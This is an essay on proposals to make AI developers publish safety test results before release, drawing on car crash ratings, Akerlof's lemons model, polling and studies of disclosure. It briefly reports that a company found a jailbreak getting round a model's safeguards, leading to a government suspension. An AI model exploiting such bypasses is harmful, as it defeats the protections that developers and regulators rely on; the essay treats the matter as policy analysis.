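# Publishing AI safety test results before release, on the model of car crash ratings

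## The proposal and the reasons given for it

Companies that train large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and some publish part of what they find. One proposal would require a company to publish its safety assessments and test reports before it distributes an AI system. Businesses and the public could then judge the system much as car buyers judge a vehicle by its crash rating, the grade a testing body gives a car after crashing it in a laboratory. The idea is a few years old. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the commitments leading AI companies made in 2023 called for public reports with the results of adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Frazier's *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, also from 2023, opened with the history of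 car safety.

The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and first makes it available. *Release* means giving people outside the developer access to the model, through an online service or by giving them the model itself. A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or how it behaves when it could cause harm. A *safety report*, which the industry often calls a system card, is the developer's published account of these tests. Most of the proposals concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

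The proposal joins four claims:

- Developers should test their systems for safety.
- They should make the results public.
- The results should appear before release.
- The developer, rather than the user, should do the work of making use safe.

Hardly anyone disputes the need for testing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document in September 2026 promising to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Publishing results is much less common than testing, and publishing them by launch day is even less common. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between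 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were out by launch day. The companies may have run other tests in private.

A government can also insist on early testing and keep everything secret. The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, but does not plan to publish the details of its framework. A commentary in Semafor's *View* pointed out that nobody tests car safety in secret.

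The claim about who does the work fits the car comparison least well. Car buyers still have to read the crash ratings and choose, and a rule that only required publication would give AI users better information but leave them with the same job. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users have no practical control over the risk. It also concedes that a model's maker cannot foresee every hazard that arises once someone else has built the model into a product. Some of the work therefore has to happen further down the supply chain, whoever ends up bearing the cost of harm.

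### What each party can find out

Suppose a school district buys a reading tutor for its eleven-year-olds. The company selling the tutor pays a developer for access to a language model and adds its own instructions, lesson material and screens. That makes the company a *deployer*, an organisation that builds an AI model into its own product or work. The pupils and teachers are the *users*. (The EU's AI Act would instead call the tutoring company a provider and the school a deployer.) *Opening the Book*, a guide for schools from the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that many education products run on existing models, whose strengths and weaknesses may carry over into the product.

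The developer knows the most about the model, including what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this information stays undisclosed. But the developer cannot see in advance this particular tutor, with its lesson plans and eleven-year-old students.

The tutoring company is in the opposite position. It can test its own product and, if its contracts allow, read what pupils type, but it knows only what the developer chooses or has to tell it about the underlying model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the European rules for high-risk uses, under which the developer must give the next company certain documents and anything further depends on a written agreement. A deployer might not ask for more. Engineers easily assume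 that a large company's model "works" because the company offers it, according to *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), and the details of the model's development are even harder to see once a third party has packaged and resold it.

The district sees mostly paperwork. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that vendors usually sign a data processing agreement, fill in a security questionnaire and go through legal, privacy and security reviews. Those steps cover how data is handled far more than what the tutor will say to a distressed child. Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Sequeira there is "always an asymmetry between what the providers know and what the districts know." A district with enough staff can run a trial, as Sumner County in Tennessee did when it tried a literacy tool for five days in one classroom, then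 in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, before keeping it. But districts have access to 3,001 digital tools on average, and no district will pilot more than a handful. Trial results can also become outdated. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) describes vendors changing the AI in their products behind the scenes, which makes it hard for schools to know whether they still have the version they tested.

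Teachers and pupils are the last to receive a tool, but they sometimes notice problems that everyone else missed. Sequeira describes a middle school teacher who, while piloting a tool, found that it misread or unfairly penalised pupils still learning English. A developer's tests could show how often a system gives such answers, which a user cannot tell from one bad answer.

A safety report on the model covers only one link of this chain. Los Angeles schools paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faces fraud charges. The problem was with the deployer, and test results for the underlying model would probably not have revealed it.

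### Publishing, rating and vetting

People who invoke car safety have at least three different policies in mind.

*Publication* obliges the developer to put its test results where others can read them. What happens next is up to the readers.

*Rating* adds a grade for people who won't read the report. Somebody has to choose the tests, run them on competing products and turn the results into a score. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, wants this for the chatbots children use. In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (2026), he says a new Youth AI Safety Institute will "crash-test" such products and publish what it finds, and he calls the work "evaluation, not regulation".

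*Vetting* requires a decision, after testing, on whether a model may be released. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo published by the think tank Third Way on 20 August, is a clear example. Sexton wants a mandatory review of frontier models in the United States that would keep models that fail off the market. At present developers submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce with a budget of $15 million, and can stop at any time. Sexton's main evidence is an order of 12 June 2026, in which the government used export controls against Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told officials. The order was issued without a systematic comparison with other models, and the government did not explain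 why it later lifted the restrictions.

Sexton considers two options for who could do the vetting. CAISI has the legal standing and could use classified information, but government agencies can take years over decisions while frontier models come out every few months, and a White House could misuse the power. The other option is licensed private auditors, which the bills now before Congress call independent verification organisations. They might move faster and be more independent of politics, but the developers they audit would pay them. One of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, would require an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the related Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

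American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no agency approves each new model before sale, so Sexton is imprecise in listing cars among the products that the United States vets first. Medicines are a better precedent than cars for vetting products, though cars are the better one for rating them.

A duty to publish test results does not by itself block any release, because it sets no standard that the results must meet. A developer could report that its model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon, then release it the same afternoon without breaching the duty. Only the developer's own judgment, a regulator with separate powers, or customers who refuse to buy could stop the release. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, even a reaction one day later comes too late, since the developer cannot recall the copies.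 Hatheway (2026) makes a similar complaint about government review in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that looking at a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight.

The three policies are easy to combine. According to Quartz (2026), a proposal Anthropic made in June 2026 would have large developers publish summaries of their test results and hire an independent evaluator to review them. The proposal would also let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Sexton, too, wants evaluations to be as open as is feasible. The Fable 5 episode suggests why openness matters, since customers learn very little when a government clears a model without giving reasons.

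### The lemons argument

The economic case for publication starts with Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which examines markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) In its model, the quality of used cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a potential buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every sale would leave both sides better off. But buyers cannot see *x*, and all cars sell at one price, *p*. Owners who value their cars at more than *p* keep them. The cars left on offer have an average quality of *p*/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody trades.

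AI models differ from used cars in that their makers can still decide how good to make them. Akerlof's more general remark fits them better: when buyers judge by the average of a market, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, and each seller has a reason to offer something worse. A developer that spends three more months on safeguards gets the same price as a rival that did not. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

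1. Developers know how safe their models are, and buyers cannot observe it.
2. Safer models therefore earn no premium, and developers invest too little in safety.
3. If developers publish their test results, deployers can compare models.
4. Outsiders can find errors in the results.
5. Developers then compete on safety, because it now pays.

Each step rests on an assumption, and some of these are shaky.

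In Akerlof's model, sellers know exactly what they are selling. AI developers know more than their customers, but the companies told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that systems behave as intended, so publishing test results cannot tell customers what the developers do not know.

**Buyers would pay for safety.** This is plausible when the buyer suffers the harm, as a school does when its AI tutor gives a child dangerous advice. It is much less plausible for the hazards that worry governments most. A business loses little if the model it uses could also help a stranger attack a power grid, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model that could not. When the harm falls on third parties, informing customers is not enough, and publication has to work through regulators, researchers and public pressure instead. I think this is the largest gap in the lemons argument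 for frontier models.

Deployers can use published results to compare models if developers run similar tests and the tests predict behaviour in use. For cars, physics makes such predictions possible. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h, which engineers can expect to withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so a good score on one set of questions guarantees little about the next. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test.

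Deployers must also use the information well. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment in which 330 people each made 30 judgments, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each judgment themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Some participants saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. When three systems in ten were lemons, the label raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten judgments, or a little over one extra correct answer. With six lemons in ten the gain was about 24 coins, and with nine in ten it was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the decline occurred because a high label became less reliable as the number of lemons rose. With nine lemons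 in ten, three of the four systems with a high label were lemons. Another group had full information in that market and could identify the good system with certainty, yet delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. The experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, and its sellers were simulated, so it is evidence about how people use disclosures but not about how developers respond to them.

**Outsiders can find errors.** To do so, they need enough detail to check a result and some assurance that the tested system is the one on sale. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, says they have neither, because no outsider can confirm that the inspected system is the one they are using or that the test record is complete. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science needs more openness because it is immature, and nobody can develop safety standards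 from opaque judgments. This argument applies even if customers never read safety reports.

One reason given for publishing results is that developers would compete on safety. IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety* predicts that systems will get safer once everyone measures them against common objectives, but it also warns that a model can do well on familiar test data and badly on anything else. Competition also requires customers who can leave. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that Google told school districts in 2026 that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. By then, New York City had announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for pupils in elementary and middle schools. The moratorium looks a little like Akerlof's shrinking market, in which buyers withdraw because they can't judge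 quality, although the parents who campaigned for it worried about learning and well-being as well as missing information.

Economists usually predict that developers of safe models will publish their test results voluntarily if disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, because buyers will assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that this often fails because sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or make it hard to understand. That evidence supports a mandatory rule over a voluntary one, but it does not single out publication as the remedy. Akerlof also lists guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller, which is close to the claim that developers should carry the burden, and licensing is similar to vetting.

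### Public support

Polling suggests that most Americans support the idea. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June how far they supported or opposed several AI regulations, including a requirement that AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 54.8% strongly supported the requirement, 34.4% supported it, 7.9% opposed it and 2.9% strongly opposed it. Verasight weighted the sample to match the adult population and gives a margin of error of 2.8 points. Support was similar across parties, at 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Strong support varied more by age, from 47% of people under 30 to 63% of those aged 65 and over.

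The question offered four answers, none of them neutral, and mentioned no costs. Support for the other policies was nearly as high, with 89% for independent review before deployment and 81% for federal power to block a risky system, so the survey cannot show which policy respondents would choose over the others. A poll of 1,007 likely voters that month, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), did make respondents choose, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Neither result shows whether respondents want disclosure before release. Verasight's disclosure question set no deadline, and the words "before deployment" appeared only in the question on outside review.

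## How car crash ratings work and what they changed

For the first half of the twentieth century, most American road safety work tried to improve drivers. Campaigners and carmakers blamed crashes on carelessness, speed and drink, and responded with training, warnings and policing. Doctors and engineers who studied crash injuries thought that redesigning cars could reduce injuries even if drivers kept making mistakes. A driver's mistake may cause a collision, but the injury comes a fraction of a second later, when someone's chest hits the steering column or their head hits the windscreen.

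Ralph Nader took that argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, a 2021 Motherboard article, recounts what followed. Journalists reported in 1966 that General Motors had been spying on Nader to try to discredit him, and Congress began to listen to him. The first federal vehicle safety standards came in 1967, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that enforces them, followed in 1970.

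By the late 1970s NHTSA was checking cars against those standards by running them into a barrier at 30 miles an hour with an instrumented dummy in the driver's seat. It was also getting about 200,000 letters a year from people who wanted to know which cars were safe. Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency, could not toughen the standard without a slow rule change. But she could test cars at 35 miles an hour, a speed at which the law did not require them to pass, and publish the results. The extra five miles an hour raises the energy of the crash by 36%. Jack Gillis, a member of her staff, put the results into a consumer guide called the *Car Book*, and most of the cars in its first edition failed. The Reagan administration dropped the guide, so Gillis left the agency and published it himself.

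This was the start of the New Car Assessment Program, or NCAP. For several years it gave the public the dummies' raw readings and the injury limits to compare them with. In budget reports for 1992, Congress asked for something clearer, and NHTSA introduced a scale of one to five stars, beginning with 1994 models.

American insurers pay for a second set of ratings. They founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and it turned towards vehicle design after William Haddon, a doctor who had been the government's first road safety chief, took charge a decade later. In the mid-1990s it began grading cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, grew out of public concern that legal standards lagged behind technology and the risks people faced on the road. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers support it. The Car Expert's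 *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* notes that the programme began crash-testing cars in 1997 against major opposition from the industry. Carmakers complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned them that July.

### From dummy readings to stars

In the US frontal test, a laboratory runs a car into a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and one the size of a small woman sits in the front passenger seat. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) describes how the agency converts the dummies' sensor readings into a star rating.

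Each reading first becomes a probability of injury. Researchers have worked out, largely from laboratory impacts on human cadavers and animals, how the load on a dummy relates to the chance that a living person would be hurt. For the head, neck and chest, the injury in question is a serious one, at level 3 or above on a standard medical scale that runs from 1 to 6. For the thigh and knee the agency starts at level 2, because shattered kneecaps often leave people disabled. The curve for the head is

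*p* = Φ((ln HIC − 7.452) / 0.740)

where HIC, the head injury criterion, is a number computed from how sharply and for how long the head accelerates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A HIC of 700, the most the federal standard allows, gives a probability of about 11%. The curve for the neck is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969*N*))

where *N* combines the stretching or squashing of the neck with its bending. Similar curves cover the chest and the thigh. The readings below are invented, but the probabilities come from the agency's curves.

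| Part of the body | What the dummy measures | Reading | Probability of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | HIC | 430 | 3% |
| Neck | *N* | 0.14 | 5% |
| Chest | Compression of the ribcage | 29 mm | 4% |
| Thigh and knee | Force along the thigh bone | 2.3 kN | 1% |

The agency then asks how likely the driver is to suffer at least one of these injuries. It treats them as independent, so the chance of escaping all four is the product of the chances of escaping each:

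*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.03)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.04)(1 − 0.01) = 1 − 0.876 = 12.4%

The 12.4% figure depends on the convenient assumption that the injuries are independent. If the same drivers tended to suffer several injuries at once, the true figure would be lower, though never below the 5% for the neck alone. Because the agency treats every car the same way, the assumption matters less for ranking cars than for estimating anyone's actual risk.

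NHTSA then compares the car's risk with a baseline. The driver's risk in this test averaged 15% across 2008 models, give or take 5 points, and NHTSA fixed the baseline at 15% so that people could compare cars from different years. Dividing 12.4% by 15% gives a relative risk of 0.83, which earns four stars.

| Stars | Probability of injury | Relative to the 15% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 10% | below 0.67 |
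| 4 | 10% to just under 15% | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| 3 | 15% to just under 20% | 1.00 to 1.32 |
| 2 | 20% to just under 40% | 1.33 to 2.66 |
| 1 | 40% or more | 2.67 or more |

If the maker of this car wanted a fifth star and had a limited budget, its engineers would work on protecting the chest. Cutting chest compression from 29 mm to 18 mm would lower the probability of chest injury to 1% and the total to 9.7%, which is enough for the fifth star. Improving only the neck reading would not be enough, because the neck curve gives a probability of nearly 4% even at a reading of zero, which would leave the total at 11.3%.

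NHTSA calculates the frontal score by averaging the driver's and front passenger's risk. If the driver's risk were 12.4% and the passenger's were 16%, which earns three stars, the average would be 14.2% and the frontal score would still be four stars. The agency also publishes each seat's result, because several commenters had warned that a summary could hide a bad one. The overall rating is a weighted average of relative risks, with 5/12 for frontal crashes, 4/12 for side crashes and 3/12 for rollovers. These weights are in line with each crash type's share of injuries to people wearing seat belts.

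General Motors wanted to weight each seat by how often people sit in it. NHTSA refused, arguing that carmakers would then have little reason to protect people in the less-used seats.

A frontal rating also doesn't measure how well a small car protects its occupants in a crash with a larger one. Hitting a rigid wall is like hitting a vehicle of the same weight, so a small hatchback and a pickup truck that both have five stars may not protect their occupants equally when they collide.

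### What the law requires, and which cars get tested

In the United States, makers certify their own cars and do not need a particular star rating to sell them. A maker that finds its cars do not meet the federal minimum standards must report it promptly, recall the cars and repair them free of charge, and it may face penalties. A low star rating triggers none of these duties. European authorities approve each type of car before sale, but that approval is also separate from the star rating. Euro NCAP explains that a car with zero stars meets the legal standards but lacks important modern safety technology.

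In 2008 NHTSA decided against letting carmakers rate their own cars, although this would have produced more ratings sooner. A maker could run several tests and report only the best result. It would also know which vehicle would be crashed, whereas the agency picks its test vehicles at random. The agency also did not have the staff to supervise the makers' laboratories. Self-certification is tolerable for the legal minimum because a false certificate can lead to a recall and a fine, but the agency had no such penalty for a false star rating.

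NHTSA has been less strict with newer features. A 2026 model can receive a checkmark for driver-assistance technology once its manufacturer attests that it has passed the criteria, according to The Brake Report's *Tesla Model Y Clears NHTSA's New Brake-Centric ADAS Tests*. NHTSA runs verification tests on a selection of vehicles. The Model Y was the first car to pass the new set, according to Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026). At the time, the agency was investigating whether another Tesla system, Full Self-Driving, might fail to detect or warn drivers in poor visibility. That investigation did not conflict with the Model Y's pass, because the tests covered four other functions.

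NHTSA crash-tests only some cars. SlashGear's *Here's How Car Safety Ratings Are Determined By The NHTSA & IIHS* reports that the agency selected 37 vehicles for testing in 2025 and that its ratings, including those carried over to essentially unchanged models, cover 87% of new vehicles. Independent laboratories carry out the tests at taxpayer expense, which was roughly $10 million a year during Barack Obama's second term. A maker that wants an earlier rating for a new or redesigned model can request and pay for an optional test.

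The IIHS waits until a car is on sale and then buys one from a dealer, although some makers later refund the price, according to Edmunds' *I Watched the IIHS Crash Test a Mazda CX-5*. This makes it hard for a maker to supply a specially prepared car. It also means that the first customers buy the car before anyone outside the company has crash-tested it, so the ratings that people cite as a model for publishing AI test results before release are themselves published after release.

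The price sticker is a showroom buyer's main safeguard against overlooking a missing rating. A 2005 law, described in the Federal Register (2011), requires every new passenger vehicle to display either its government ratings or a statement that it has none. The detailed rule in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, gives makers little control over how ratings are presented. The full safety label must cover at least 8% of the sticker or meet a minimum size, and makers may add nothing to it. A new rating must appear on cars built 30 days or more after the maker learns of it. A car with no ratings may carry a smaller label, which begins "This vehicle has not been rated by the government" and lists the missing scores. If NHTSA has picked the car for testing, the full label can read "To Be Rated" instead.

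Under the rules, a company that modifies a rated car before its first sale may have to add a second label warning that the stars "may no longer be applicable". Similarly, an AI deployer can make changes that mean the original test results no longer apply.

### Ratings and real deaths

A crash rating is of little use if the test results don't match what happens on the road. Counting deaths by model is a poor way to check, because cars differ in who drives them and how. SlashGear's *IIHS Crash Test Results Show Which Type Of Car Is Most Likely* covers the institute's 2026 list of the vehicles with the highest driver death rates. The Kia Rio and the Nissan Versa come first, and their very small size explains much of their high death rates. The next three, the Chrysler 300 and two Dodge muscle cars, are all large, so their rates are more likely due to how people drive them.

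Collisions between two cars allow a fairer comparison, because both cars are in the same crash. In 396 head-on collisions between cars that matched models from NHTSA's early tests, a belted driver in a car with a good combined score had, on average, a 20% to 25% lower risk of death than the driver of an equally heavy car with a poor score. The comparison adjusted for the drivers' age and sex, which affect the chance of surviving a given impact.

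Charles Farmer of the IIHS did similar work on the institute's own frontal test, in which only part of the car's front strikes a barrier. His *Relationships of Frontal Offset Crash Test Results to Real-World Driver Fatality Rates* (2005) found that drivers of better-rated vehicles were less likely to die in head-on crashes. The institute usually summarizes its research as showing that drivers of vehicles rated good in this test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

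Teoh and Lund (2011), also of the IIHS, studied side crashes in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*. They divided the number of drivers killed in left-side impacts between 2000 and 2009 by the estimated number involved in such impacts, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Compared with drivers of vehicles rated poor, drivers were 49% less likely to die in vehicles rated marginal, 64% less likely in those rated acceptable and 70% less likely in those rated good.

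This study is more convincing than a plain comparison of well-rated and poorly rated cars for two reasons. Teoh and Lund included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so the presence of airbags cannot explain the gap. They also got similar results when they repeated the analysis with deaths per registered vehicle, which makes it unlikely that drivers of well-rated cars just had fewer or milder crashes. Cautious people may still choose safer cars, and age and sex are only rough measures of caution.

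Swedish researchers tested Euro NCAP's stars with a method that needs no estimate of how many cars were exposed to a crash. Take every collision between a car of type A and some other car. Count the crashes in which both drivers were hurt, those in which only A's driver was hurt and those in which only the other driver was hurt. The relative risk in A is then

(both + only A) / (both + only the other)

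With 20, 40 and 60 crashes in the three groups, the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so A's drivers had a 25% lower risk of injury. The method assumes that the two cars experience an equally violent crash. A heavier car changes speed less than a lighter one, so the analysis must account for differences in weight separately.

In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, as measured by severe and fatal injuries. They found no such difference for minor injuries. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) studied more crashes and newer cars in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*. Five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than two-star cars, a 23% lower risk of a serious or fatal injury and a 68% lower risk of a fatal one.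 The last figure has a margin of error of 32 percentage points either way, because few of the crashes were fatal. The larger reductions for more serious injuries are still what one would hope for, since the tests imitate severe crashes and reveal little about minor injuries such as whiplash in low-speed collisions.

Most of this evidence comes from people with ties to the rating bodies. Farmer, Teoh and Lund worked for the IIHS, and Tingvall has chaired Euro NCAP. But the studies use official crash records, and their findings agree across two continents and several tests, so the ratings probably measure real differences in safety.

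It is harder to establish whether the ratings *caused* cars to improve. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says 30 Years of Crash Testing Have Saved Nearly 50,000 Lives* (2026) reports the institute's own estimate that improvements prompted by its crash tests prevented 48,352 deaths between 1999 and 2024. The institute values those lives at $538 billion, against about $600 million that insurers paid for the programme. The estimate depends on how much makers would have improved their cars anyway, under pressure from regulation, lawsuits and rivals, which nobody can observe. The $600 million also leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger structures and passed on to buyers. Even if the institute had overestimated the lives saved by a factor of ten, about 4,800 lives for $600 million would be an unusually good return on a testing budget.

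### Designing to the test

Carmakers know the tests in advance and design cars to do well on them. Up to a point, this is what the tests are for, because the added protection also helps in many crashes that differ from the tests. But designing for the tests can leave cars weaker in the kinds of crashes they don't cover.

The clearest case of carmakers improving only what was tested came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 2016. Four years earlier, it had introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Makers strengthened their cars, and good ratings became common. The institute then crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating again, and the Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor. Some makers had reinforced only the driver's side. The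 institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year.

The same thing happened with the back seat over a longer period, probably without anyone deciding to neglect it. For decades the IIHS put an adult dummy only in the front, because the back was clearly safer in a head-on crash. Makers then made front seats much safer. By the time the institute looked at the injury records again, the risk of death was 46% higher in the back, according to NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026). (Young children should still ride there, mainly because front airbags can hurt them.) The institute added a small rear dummy in 2022 and tightened the test in 2024, after which 20% fewer vehicles qualified for its awards. Two minivans had earned an award under older versions of the test, but none did in 2025.

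A different problem arises when nearly every car does well. Fewer than 30% of the 1979 models that NHTSA tested would have earned four or five stars for the driver in a frontal crash, compared with 98% of the 2007 models. The agency responded with the tougher method described above, which set five stars at the level of roughly the best 15% of 2008 models for the driver in a frontal crash. Five stars soon became common again. Motherboard counted 353 vehicles that NHTSA had rated for the 2020 model year. Of these, 73% had five stars, and all the rest except the Ford Transit van had four. In 2024 the agency left the crash ratings themselves unchanged, although ABC News' *US to add features such as blind spot warnings and pedestrian detection* reported that most vehicles were getting five stars.

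The fixed baseline keeps a star's meaning steady from year to year, but as cars improve, more of them almost inevitably meet the same standard, and buyers can no longer tell them apart by their ratings. Claybrook told Motherboard that differences between cars remain but that the standard is too low to reveal them.

Euro NCAP, by contrast, revises its criteria every three years and lets a rating expire after six. Five stars therefore require more in 2026 than they did in 2016, and buyers cannot safely compare stars from different years. Cars can still earn the top grade under tougher rules. The first two to go through the 2026 tests, a BMW and a Zeekr, both got five stars. Until 2025, Euro NCAP also capped a car's overall rating at the level of its weakest area, whereas the American formula lets a strong side test make up for a weaker frontal one.

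Pedestrian protection took the longest to enter the American ratings. Euro NCAP has tested how cars injure pedestrians since its first year. In 2008 NHTSA called a pedestrian rating premature. It proposed one in 2015, with a target of 2018, but missed the target. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of the European methods, starting with 2026 models. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that the carmakers' trade group then asked for more time, complaining that the agency had not published the test procedures and that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings. NHTSA delayed the start to 2027 models.

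NHTSA released the first results on 18 September 2026. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from ten manufacturers as having met the criteria. In 2022, US pedestrian deaths had reached their highest level since 1981. Speed, street design and the size of American vehicles all matter, so it would be unfair to blame that on the lack of a test. But for 29 years after the European tests began, American carmakers got no credit in the government's ratings for designing bonnets that injured pedestrians less.

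### Buyers and makers

A rating can improve safety in two ways. Buyers may read it and choose a safer product, or makers may change the product to get a better score. The two usually work together, because makers care about scores they expect buyers to notice. But they have different limits, and evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

In 1980 a vice president at Ford told Gillis that safety doesn't sell, as every other car company had. Gillis ran focus groups and found that people did leave safety out of their decisions, but because they believed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were about equally safe, which Ford had missed. Ratings could correct the second belief. Motherboard credits them with doing so and describes buyers moving towards better-scoring cars within the same class, but its evidence is mostly the recollection of people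 who ran the programmes. A careful measurement would have to separate the effect of the ratings from everything else that changes when a maker redesigns a car, including its looks and price.

Buyers also find ratings harder to use than the designers expect. Before adding crash-avoidance technology to its programme in 2008, NHTSA showed four focus groups in the Washington area several ways of presenting it. The participants overwhelmingly objected to stars, multiple check marks and letter grades, even with a key, and preferred a simple list of the features a car had. They considered the features nice to have, and the agency suspected they did not know how many deaths such features could prevent.

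The response of makers is easier to see. The Nissan Kicks got a poor rating in the IIHS test that emphasises back-seat passengers. IIHS (2026) reports that Nissan changed the rear seat belts and that cars built after June 2026 rate good. Everyone who buys one of those cars gets the better belts, including people who have never heard of the institute. Makers also showed that they care about the ratings when their trade group complained that too few vehicles would earn top marks for pedestrian protection and asked for a delay.

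Crash ratings can work even though many buyers ignore them, mainly because makers change their cars to score better. A maker has a reason to do this if it believes that enough customers, journalists or rivals will notice a bad score. It also needs to know what the test involves and be able to fix what the test finds. The same incentive can lead makers to design for the test rather than for safety more broadly, so a rating body has to keep changing its tests. Design changes can also protect people who are not customers, such as pedestrians, but only once somebody tests for that protection.

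Two other well-known ratings show how easily the benefits can be overstated. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, based on inspections the county already carried out. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became sensitive to their grades, so both diners and owners seemed to respond. It also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, the grades were a standard example of disclosure that worked.

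Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalyzed the hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that it did not support the claimed health benefit. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. They ran the same analysis on other southern California counties that had not changed their restaurant grading and found the same apparent effect. This does not prove that grades are useless, and diners may well have shifted towards restaurants with an A. But the fall in illness had been the best evidence that kitchens became cleaner, and higher inspection scores can also come from more lenient inspectors.

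Report cards on heart surgeons had a worse result. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere. They found a gain on the buyers' side, where patients and hospitals became better matched. But surgeons and hospitals also became more selective, operating more on healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise the published death rates. On balance, spending rose and outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest patients, at least in the short run.

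New York's health officials gave a very different account of the same years. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that risk-adjusted deaths after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. That figure covers only people who had the operation, so it leaves out anyone a surgeon turned away. Dranove and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by following a wider group of heart patients, whether or not they had surgery, so their study is the better test of whether the report cards helped patients as a whole.

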